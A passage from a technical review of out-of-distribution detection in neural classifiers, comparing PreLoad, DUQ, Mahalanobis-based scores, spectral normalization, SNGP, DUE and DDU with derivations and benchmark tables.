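| Standard | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.566 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 0.854 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Ordinary extra class | 0.000 / 0.999 | 0.535 / 1.000 | 0.800 / 0.800 | 0.200 / 0.400 | 0.200 / 0.200 |
| DDU | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
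| PreLoad | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Outlier Exposure, fine-tuned | 0.990 / 0.995 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.993 / 0.931 | 1.000 / 0.995 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| DOE, fine-tuned | 0.568 / 0.998 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.993 | 1.000 / 0.996 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.384 / 0.816 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

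DDU scores inputs by the density of their feature vectors, and the energy method trains a score computed from all the logits. Only DDU and PreLoad detect every far-away input. The results for the ordinary extra class closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 on scaled noise is 0.200 with a standard error of 0.200, as would happen if one run in five failed completely and the other four succeeded. Whether the extra class has the largest slope apparently depends on the random initialization.

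### PreLoad on ordinary OOD inputs

The second experiment used inputs within the normal pixel range. The table gives each classifier's FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets, four of real images and two of noise (uniform and smoothed).

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.109 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.511 | 0.772 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.055 | 0.317 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.602 |
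| Ordinary extra class | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.275 |
| DDU | 0.477 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.380 | 0.660 |
| PreLoad | 0.066 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.259 |
| Outlier Exposure, fine-tuned | 0.047 | 0.317 | 0.016 | 0.200 | 0.706 |
| DOE, fine-tuned | 0.043 | 0.207 | 0.013 | 0.151 | 0.543 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.156 | 0.494 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 0.084 | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.395 |

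DDU is perfect on far-away inputs but not on these sets. PreLoad does well on both tests, but on these sets it performs about as well as the ordinary extra class. The gain on ordinary images therefore seems to come from training an extra class on outliers, while the squared features account for the reliable behaviour on scaled inputs.

The averages also don't show how results differ between near OOD tests. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images was 0.588 with standard training, 0.334 with Outlier Exposure and 0.273 with PreLoad. PreLoad did not help the CIFAR-100 classifier, which accepted 79.2% of CIFAR-10 images after standard training, 80.5% with PreLoad and 88.9% with fine-tuned PreLoad.

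Training PreLoad from scratch reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a trained network reduced accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points, but the fine-tuned version detected ordinary OOD inputs less well. Fine-tuned PreLoad had the lowest calibration error on MNIST digits rotated by more than 30 degrees. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both versions of Outlier Exposure were better calibrated.

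In the limit far from the training data, PreLoad's behaviour depends on the form of the extra logit, not on the choice of training outliers. On ordinary images, however, the extra class has to learn from auxiliary outliers, and it is difficult to choose ones that resemble the inputs the classifier will receive.

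## Can the output layer measure distance to the training data?

PreLoad relies on a squared extra logit far from the training data and on auxiliary outliers everywhere else. An output layer can work without outliers by comparing each input with stored examples or averages of the training data, so that its scores fall as the input moves away from all of them.

### The radial basis function theorem

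A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input x and N stored points, here the training inputs x₁, …, x_N:

z_k = α_k1 · exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + α_kN · exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

Training sets the coefficients α, and γ controls how quickly each bump decays. Hein and colleagues proved a bound for these networks alongside their result on ReLU networks. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored point. Every exponential is then at most exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most A · exp(−γr²). Here A is the sum of |α_kl − α_jl| over all stored points l, for the pair of classes k and j that makes it largest. If no two logits differ by more than log(1 + Kε), every class probability is within ε of 1/K. Solving for r gives the condition

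r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

For ten classes, a tolerance ε of 0.01, A = 100 and γ = 1, log(1 + Kε) is 0.0953. The ratio is 1,049, its logarithm is 6.96, and r must be at least 2.64. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Making the coefficients a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.40. The bound holds in every direction.

But 2.64 is a very short distance between images. Two small colour photographs whose 3,072 pixel values all differ by 0.1 are 5.5 apart, so with these settings the network would give nearly uniform confidence on ordinary test images too. A smaller γ widens the bumps, but pixel distance remains a poor guide to what a picture shows. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

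### Measuring distance between feature vectors

A network can instead measure distance between feature vectors, because training tends to place images of the same class close together in feature space. The bound still holds with r as a distance in that space, but an input far from the training data may not have a distant feature vector.

Along a ray ax, the feature vector in the final linear region is aUx + c. If at least one unit keeps growing, Ux is not zero, and the distance to every stored point grows in proportion to a. Otherwise, the feature vector stays constant and may be very close to the training features.

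For example, suppose a classifier separates numbers near 0 from numbers near 6 using a single feature, max(0, 5 − x). This feature is 0 for all the training inputs near 6 and also for 6,000, so any score computed from it is the same for 6,000 as for those training inputs.

### DUQ: one centroid per class

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, revived an idea that researchers had tried with convolutional networks in the 1990s and soon abandoned because it was hard to train. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with one stored point per class, the centroid e_c. Each class also has its own weight matrix W_c, which maps the feature vector φ to a list of n numbers. The score for class c is

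s_c = exp( −‖W_cφ − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

The length scale σ sets how quickly the score falls. With σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in every entry gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.011. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score to judge whether the input is familiar. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to zero.

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For an example of class y, it is

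−log s_y − (the sum over all other classes c of log(1 − s_c))

This pulls W_yφ towards its own centroid and pushes the other projections away from theirs. DUQ updates the centroids with running averages instead of gradient descent. For each class, it keeps a running count of examples and a running total of their vectors W_cφ. After every batch, it multiplies both by a factor such as 0.999, adds 0.001 times the batch's count and total, and sets the centroid to the total divided by the count. With these values, a batch's influence halves after about 690 further batches, which keeps the centroids stable. A penalty on large weights stops the centroids from drifting ever further outwards.

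Nothing in this loss controls what happens away from the training data, where the network could map strange inputs onto familiar features (feature collapse). DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ(s₁ + … + s_K)‖² − 1 )²

The gradient ∇ₓ gives how fast the summed scores change with each input value. The penalty pushes the gradient's length toward 1, because longer gradients make the scores jump and shorter ones make them insensitive to the input. On the two interleaved crescents, DUQ with this penalty gave high certainty only near the data. Without the penalty, or with a version that penalized only long gradients, patches of high certainty extended well beyond the data.

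van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty affects only one direction at each input, out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and they acknowledge that features could still collapse in the others. They also give a reason why sensitivity may conflict with accuracy. If the label depends only on the first of two measurements, a good classifier can ignore the second, and the input (1, 1000) then looks the same as (1, 0). Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the second measurement is a blood value or the temperature of a distant planet.

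### How well DUQ detects unfamiliar images

The table shows AUROC for networks whose designs differ only in the output layer. The networks in the first column were trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST), with digits as the OOD set.

| Method | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ, no gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
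| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On the clothing images, nearly all of the gain comes from the output layer, and a stronger penalty (λ = 1) lowers AUROC to 0.934. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty is worse than an ordinary network, so measuring distance to centroids is not enough by itself. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that the varied images within each class make the network more likely to collapse them together. The penalty reduces accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The researchers chose its strength for CIFAR-10 without OOD data, by checking how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images.

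DUQ took 103 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for the ensemble. At test time, it was only 25% slower than the ordinary network.

DUQ has proved hard to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 with DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Training then worked with careful tuning, but the results varied a lot, with an AUROC on SVHN of 0.887 ± 0.063, compared with 0.896 ± 0.016 for DDU. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) also removes the penalty and uses a feature extractor whose design limits its sensitivity.

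### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, add a distance score to a classifier that has already finished training. One pass through the training data gives the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

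D_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

and the score is minus the smallest D_c. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar features vary little. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to D_c where the variance is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 100.

The justification starts from a model in which each class's features follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ. Multiplying out the distance gives

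D_c = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in φ, so the result is an ordinary softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian, although this does not follow. The canceled term grows with the square of the feature vector's length, so the distance contains information that the softmax probabilities do not.

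Two additions improve the score. The first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for familiar images. The second computes scores at several layers and adds them using learned weights. The table shows the results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.899 | 0.675 |
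| ODIN | 0.967 | 0.135 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.939 | 0.455 |
| Mahalanobis, with changed pixels | 0.983 | 0.077 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 0.086 |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 0.991 | 0.036 |

These results depend on tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test images. When they tuned on adversarial versions of the training images instead, the AUROC on SVHN for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the FPR95 rose from 0.081 to 0.581. The AUROC was still higher than with confidence (0.795), but the drop seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that tuning without OOD data maintains performance.

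They also used the score to detect adversarial images, with an AUROC of 0.958 against a strong attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Those attacks targeted only the classifier. Meinke and Hein's attack around noise images targeted the detector, and it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

### Prototypes, relative distances and nearest neighbours

A prototype classifier, such as DUQ, assigns an input to the class whose stored representative is nearest. The simplest version stores only the class averages and uses Euclidean distance, which amounts to replacing Σ with the identity matrix. Lee and colleagues found that this detected Tiny ImageNet images less well than Mahalanobis distance did. Prototypes let one add a class by averaging its features, without retraining. When Lee and colleagues added 50 classes to a network trained on the other 50 classes of CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0% on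 a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for an updated softmax layer.

The class averages may matter less for detection than this suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version with one average and one covariance for all the training data did almost as well. Ren and colleagues (2021) turned that global distance into a correction. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts it from the distance to each class:

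D_c − (φ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (φ − μ₀)

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the average and covariance of all the training features together. The aim is to detect near OOD images, whose features may be unremarkable overall but fit no class well.

The subtraction can also make very distant inputs appear close to the training data. Suppose two equally common classes have averages (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each feature has variance 1 within each class. The global variances are then 10 and 1. The point (3, 100) has a squared distance of 10,000 from the second class and 10,000.9 from the global average, so its relative distance is −0.9. The centre of the second class, (3, 0), has the same relative distance, because deviations in directions that do not separate the classes cancel out.

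Nearest-neighbour detection stores the feature vector of every training image and scores a new input by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, without assuming a shape for each class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance, which ignores the length of the feature vectors. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the approach is flexible and can capture fine structure that the Mahalanobis ellipsoids miss, but *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each input with individual training examples can take a lot of computation for large datasets.

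### Normalising the length of the features

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet classifiers and poorly on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced this to the length of the feature vectors. High-dimensional vectors drawn from a Gaussian should have nearly equal lengths, but in many networks the lengths of the feature vectors vary widely, both within and between classes. In these networks, short vectors get small distances whether or not the image resembles the training data.

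They demonstrated this with SwinV2-B, a transformer that is 87.1% accurate on ImageNet. They multiplied the feature vectors of unfamiliar images by a constant and left those of ImageNet images unchanged. At a factor of 2, the detector detected every unfamiliar image. At about 0.5 it accepted all of them, and it still did at 0, where their feature vectors are all zero. This can happen because the squared distance from a training image's feature vector to its class average is 1,024 on average, the number of features. The zero vector can easily be closer than that to some class average. A ReLU network also produces the zero vector when its last hidden layer outputs only zeros, so the plain detector may fail on those inputs.

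The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, covariance and distances, and has nothing to tune. The table shows FPR95 averaged over 44 ImageNet classifiers from the May 2025 Mahalanobis++ comparison. The five OOD sets come from the OpenOOD benchmark. One of the benchmark's two near-OOD sets is NINCO, whose creators removed images of ImageNet classes. ViM is a detector that uses both features and logits.

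| Score | All five sets | Two near sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.527 | 0.656 | 0.589 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.489 | 0.695 | 0.615 |
| ViM | 0.419 | 0.627 | 0.549 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.538 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.418 | 0.588 | 0.492 |
| Relative, normalised | 0.389 | 0.533 | 0.432 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.349 | 0.529 | 0.429 |

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks and was the best of all the methods on 30. It failed none of 17 simple synthetic tests, such as images of a single colour, while the plain distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of them with three different networks. A test counts as failed if the FPR95 is at least 0.1. Mahalanobis++ still accepts more than half of the near OOD images on average. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the method by also using how much an input's distances to the different class averages vary.

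Most of these networks are not ReLU networks, but the ordinary ResNets are, and their results follow a different pattern that is not visible in the averages. The table gives their FPR95 on the two near sets and the three far sets.

| Network and sets | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, near | 0.883 | 0.755 | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.624 |
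| ResNet-50, far | 0.542 | 0.322 | 0.430 | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| ResNet-101, near | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.599 |
| ResNet-101, far | 0.342 | 0.277 | 0.334 | 0.508 | 0.714 |
| ResNet-152, near | 0.810 | 0.713 | 0.555 | 0.606 | 0.586 |
| ResNet-152, far | 0.328 | 0.265 | 0.269 | 0.459 | 0.687 |

For all three networks, normalising the features or subtracting the global distance improves near OOD detection and makes far OOD detection worse. The relative distance loses the most on the far sets, as expected from the two-class example. The results differ for a second ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together. The plain distance almost completely fails on it, with an FPR95 of 0.955 over all five sets, and normalising the features lowers this to 0.445.

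On CIFAR-100, normalising lowered the average FPR95 over eight networks from 0.525 to 0.441, an improvement similar to the one on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18, FPR95 fell only from 0.795 to 0.729.

### What each score does on scaled inputs

The table assumes that at least one feature keeps growing as an input x is multiplied by larger and larger values of a. The storage figures are for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. The network itself has about 26 million weights. The DUQ row uses centroids of length 512, the setting in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimates.

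| Method | Numbers stored | As a grows |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 1.05 billion | Every class score tends to 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 6.2 million | Distance grows with a² |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 10.4 million | Grows with a², except in directions that do not separate the classes |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 2.6 billion | Distance levels off |
| Mahalanobis++ | 6.2 million | Distance levels off |

For DUQ and the plain Mahalanobis distance, any fixed threshold therefore flags the input once a is large enough. This can fail in DUQ if a class's matrix W_c maps the growing direction to zero, because that class's score then stays fixed. It can also fail for the Mahalanobis distance if a unit is off for every training image, because Σ then has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, gives that unit no weight, so even an unlimited increase in its activation doesn't affect the distance.

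Mahalanobis++ loses the guarantee. As with a cosine head, the direction of the feature vector approaches a limit as a grows, so the distance levels off at a constant, and training does nothing to make that constant large. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by a multiplies its feature vector by exactly a, so a training image gets the same score at 1,000 times its original brightness. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), normalising removes the score's dependence on the feature norm, which is what reveals a scaled input. If every unit switches off, the feature vector has no direction and the score is undefined.

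A system could compute both distances and flag an input if either is large. This adds little computation because both distances use the same feature vector. However, the system would reject familiar images more often unless each threshold were looser than it would be alone.

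## Why constrain the hidden layers with spectral normalization?

A distance-based output layer cannot detect an unfamiliar input if the hidden layers map that input to the same features as a training image. This problem is called feature collapse, and DUQ's gradient penalty is meant to prevent it. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, has become the more common method.

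Ordinary training naturally leads to collapse because it selects for features that separate the known classes and does nothing to preserve other information. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that an ordinary network may place two inputs anywhere in feature space, however close or far apart the inputs are.

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed the effect of spectral normalization on two interleaved crescents of points. With a Gaussian process (GP) on top of a 12-layer network, uncertainty still depended strongly on the distance from the decision boundary, so it was low at some points far from the data. When they also applied spectral normalization to the hidden layers, the uncertainty closely resembled that of a GP applied directly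 to the inputs.

### The spectral norm and how to estimate it

The spectral norm of a matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Power iteration estimates it as follows:

1. Start with any vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv, scale it to length 1 and call it u.
3. Compute Wᵀu, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

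Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's stretch, so v turns toward the direction with the largest stretch. Suppose W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and v starts halfway between them. The estimate never exceeds the true value, and here it rises from 2.24 to 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two.

During training, spectral normalization replaces W with cW/λ if the estimate λ is above a chosen limit c, and otherwise leaves W alone. Liu and colleagues found one round of power iteration per training step sufficient. One round is enough because the weights change little between steps, so each step can start from the previous step's vector.

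### The two-sided distance bound

A limit on stretching does not prevent collapse by itself, since a matrix of zeros has a spectral norm of 0 and maps everything to the same point. The protection comes from residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input:

h(x) = x + g(x), with g(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If the spectral norm of W is at most c, then g(x) and g(x′) are at most c‖x − x′‖ apart. In other words, g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. The difference between the block's two outputs is

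h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second part can lengthen or cancel the first, but by no more than c times its length. For c below 1, this gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

Distinct inputs therefore stay distinct. Over L blocks, the factors become (1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L, which the table lists for ten blocks.

| c | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
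| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

At c = 0.9, the bound is almost useless. It guarantees only that two photographs 5.5 apart have features at least 0.00000000055 apart. Real networks may do much better, since the worst case requires every block to cancel almost all of the same difference, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A small c gives a meaningful bound but severely limits how much each block can change its input, and therefore what the network can learn.

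### What image classifiers do to the bound

The bound also assumes that no layer outputs fewer values than it receives. A Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. Within any linear region, a 640 × 3,072 matrix maps changes in the input to changes in the features, so there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which the input can move without changing any feature. The network in the crescents experiment expanded two input values to 128, so it did not have to discard anything. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) accept that strict distance preservation is impossible in classifiers that reduce dimension, and probably undesirable.

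Much of the reduction comes from downsampling, for example by keeping every second pixel. The rows 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 then both become 1, 1, so a fine pattern looks the same as a flat surface. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* analyses this loss in terms of spatial frequencies and proves that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between low-pass filtered inputs, meaning images with the finest detail removed. Two images that differ only in fine texture can still become indistinguishable.

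Convolutions make the spectral norm harder to control. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) explains that the common shortcut of reshaping a convolution's weights into a matrix and normalising that matrix does not control the norm of the whole operation. For example, a filter that adds three neighbouring values has the weights (1, 1, 1), which form a one-row matrix with norm √3, or about 1.73. But the filter turns a long row of ones into a row of threes, so dividing its weights by 1.73 still leaves a stretch of 1.73. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes an exact alternative, which uses a Fourier transform to find the norm at every spatial frequency and takes the largest, and one that needs less computation, which runs power iteration on the convolution itself.

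Batch normalization can also undo the limit, because it divides each channel by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, distances along the channel grow tenfold before any learned rescaling.

In practice, Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for their Wide ResNet because tighter limits on convolutions reduced accuracy. The lower factor, 1 − c, is then negative, so the theorem does not rule out collapse. They acknowledged this gap in 2020, asking whether their method controlled the norm precisely enough or whether some other mechanism explained its results.

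Even an exact bound would apply to raw distances between inputs, not differences in meaning. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states the requirement in terms of a distance that is positive only between inputs that differ in meaning. Raw distance can be large between inputs with the same meaning, such as a photograph and a noisy copy of it, and small between inputs with opposite meanings, such as a sentence and the same sentence with "not" added.

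### SNGP

Liu and colleagues motivate their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), with a worst-case argument in which the true label of an input from outside the training domain could be anything. Under the Brier score with ten classes, a certain but wrong prediction has a loss of 2, whereas a uniform prediction has a loss of 0.9 whatever the true label is. They prove that the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. The best overall prediction is then a weighted average of the learned prediction and the uniform one, as in CCU and ProoD, where the weight on the learned prediction is the probability that the input belongs to the task. They add that this is conservative when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one, as pickup trucks resemble trucks.

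SNGP does not calculate that probability. It uses a GP output layer whose predictions should return to uniform as the features move away from the training data. The method has four parts:

1. Train a residual network and apply spectral normalization to its hidden weights after every training step.
2. Replace the output layer with one that first computes D random features, r = √(2/D) · cos(b − Mφ), from the feature vector φ. Training leaves the random matrix M and the random offsets b fixed. The logit of class k is r · β_k, where β_k is a vector of trained weights.
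3. During the last pass through the training data, build the matrix I + (the sum over training examples of p_k(1 − p_k)rrᵀ) for each class, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Its inverse Σ_k is the covariance of β_k, as in a last-layer Laplace approximation.
4. For a new input, compute the mean logit r · β_k and the variance rᵀΣ_k r, then average the softmax over the resulting Gaussians.

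The random features replace the exact GP. The product of two such cosines, averaged over random draws of M and b, reproduces the squared exponential kernel, for the same reason that sine units give a stationary kernel. With D = 1,024, the matrices to invert have 1,024 rows instead of the 50,000 that an exact GP would need for CIFAR-10.

The 2020 version averages the softmax over ten draws from the Gaussians, without running the network again. The 2022 version instead uses a mean-field approximation, which shrinks each mean logit with the same formula as a Bayesian last layer and applies the softmax once. Liu and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. They also choose an overall variance scale for the GP using a small set of held-out familiar data. This scale affects calibration much more than OOD detection.

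### SNGP on scaled inputs

If distances in feature space keep growing along a ray, an exact GP with this kernel returns to its prior, and all classes become equally likely. Even a tiny lower factor is enough to guarantee this in the limit, but the input might have to be extremely large before the feature distances become large.

With 1,024 cosines the result is slightly weaker. The length of r never exceeds √2, so the logit of class k never exceeds √2‖β_k‖, and confidence cannot approach 1. If the features keep moving, each cosine oscillates at its own rate and the logit fluctuates around zero, with a typical size of ‖β_k‖/32. Confidence therefore comes close to 1/K but does not converge to it. Liu and colleagues saw such periodic fluctuations when they compared the random features with an exact GP on a one-dimensional problem.

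Their implementation weakens the argument further because it applies layer normalization to the features before the GP layer. As with Mahalanobis++, the features' distance to the training data then levels off as an input is scaled up, so confidence is not guaranteed to fall to chance.

### Why spectral normalization alone leaves the problem in place

A spectrally normalized network with an ordinary output layer is still a ReLU network, so the scaling theorem applies. Spectral normalization limits how fast the gap between logits grows but doesn't stop the growth. If it halved the slope in the earlier two-class example, from 0.4 to 0.2, confidence would reach 0.9991 at a = 40 instead of a = 20.

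The lower distance bound can make overconfidence worse. Some ordinary ReLU networks avoid asymptotic overconfidence because their last hidden layer switches off along a ray, and the bound prevents this. On the crescents, Liu and colleagues found that spectral normalization with an ordinary output layer improved the features but left confidence high away from the data.

### DUE and DDU

Later methods keep the constrained hidden layers and change what follows them. DUE, described in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), uses a variational GP, which summarises the training data with a small set of learned points. It places the GP directly on the last convolutional layer because first reducing the features to 25 numbers would increase the risk of collapse. It also extends spectral normalization to batch normalization by dividing the layer's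 learned scale by its Lipschitz constant. On the crescents, DUE's uncertainty was close to ideal, while a GP on an ordinary feed-forward network gave certain predictions even far from the data.

When Liu and colleagues tested a variational GP on their one-dimensional problem, its mean did not return to zero away from the data and depended on where the learned inducing points lay. They note that newer variational methods may not have this weakness.

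DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021 and published at the CVPR conference in 2023, keeps the ordinary softmax output. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and scores an input by the total density

π₁ N(φ; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(φ; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here π_k is the share of training examples in class k, and μ_k and Σ_k are the average and covariance of their features. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, DDU gives each class its own covariance and adds up the densities instead of using only the nearest class. DDU detected every heavily scaled input in the tests by Rashid and colleagues, who also point out that it needs a fitting step after training and a threshold for each dataset. However, the class probabilities still become overconfident.

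Using a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of memory and data. For a 1,000-class ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, these matrices contain 4.2 billion numbers, about 160 times as many as the network has weights. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 500 training images, fewer than the 640 features of a Wide ResNet, so its covariance matrix can't be inverted without a correction. Liu and colleagues consider methods that put a variational GP or a Gaussian mixture on such networks too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

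### Accuracy, detection and cost

The table shows the 2022 results for a Wide ResNet, averaged over ten training runs. Each ensemble has ten members. The middle four columns give AUROC, with confidence as the score, and the last column gives the calibration error on CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, damaged images |
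|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4% | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.258 |
| Spectral normalization only | 80.5% | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.268 |
| GP layer only | 80.3% | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.059 |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.146 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 82.5% | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.064 |

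SNGP detects house numbers better than the ensemble does, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it barely improves near-OOD detection, where the ensemble is better. Combining the two gives the best near-OOD results.

SNGP is also much faster than an ensemble. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for the ensemble. Training took somewhat longer because Liu and colleagues used 250 passes through the data instead of the usual 200.

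On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with SNGP was 76.1% accurate, compared with 76.2% for the plain network and 77.9% for an ensemble. Its calibration error was 0.013, lower than the plain network's 0.032 and the ensemble's 0.017. Liu and colleagues report no out-of-distribution detection results for that network.

### Does the constraint or the output layer do the work?

For these image classifiers, nearly all of the improvement comes from the GP output layer. In the table, spectral normalization alone does no better than the plain network, and the GP layer alone does about as well as SNGP. The largest difference between the last two, 0.835 against 0.846, is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.02 on each figure.

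The 2020 results looked more favourable to the constraint. For the CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as the OOD set, the area under the precision–recall curve (another detection measure, where 1 is perfect) was 0.882 for the plain network, 0.879 with spectral normalization alone, 0.876 with the GP layer alone and 0.923 with both. The 2020 OOD score depends on the size of all the logits, while the 2022 table uses confidence. The benefit of the constraint therefore seems to depend on the score and the training settings.

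Spectral normalization helped more consistently on data other than images. The table gives AUROC for two models. One is a BERT language model that recognises which of 150 services a request concerns and must detect requests that concern none of them. The other is a network that identifies ten kinds of bacteria from DNA and must detect 60 other kinds.

| Method | Requests | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
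| Plain network | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| GP layer only | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| SNGP | 0.969 | 0.672 |
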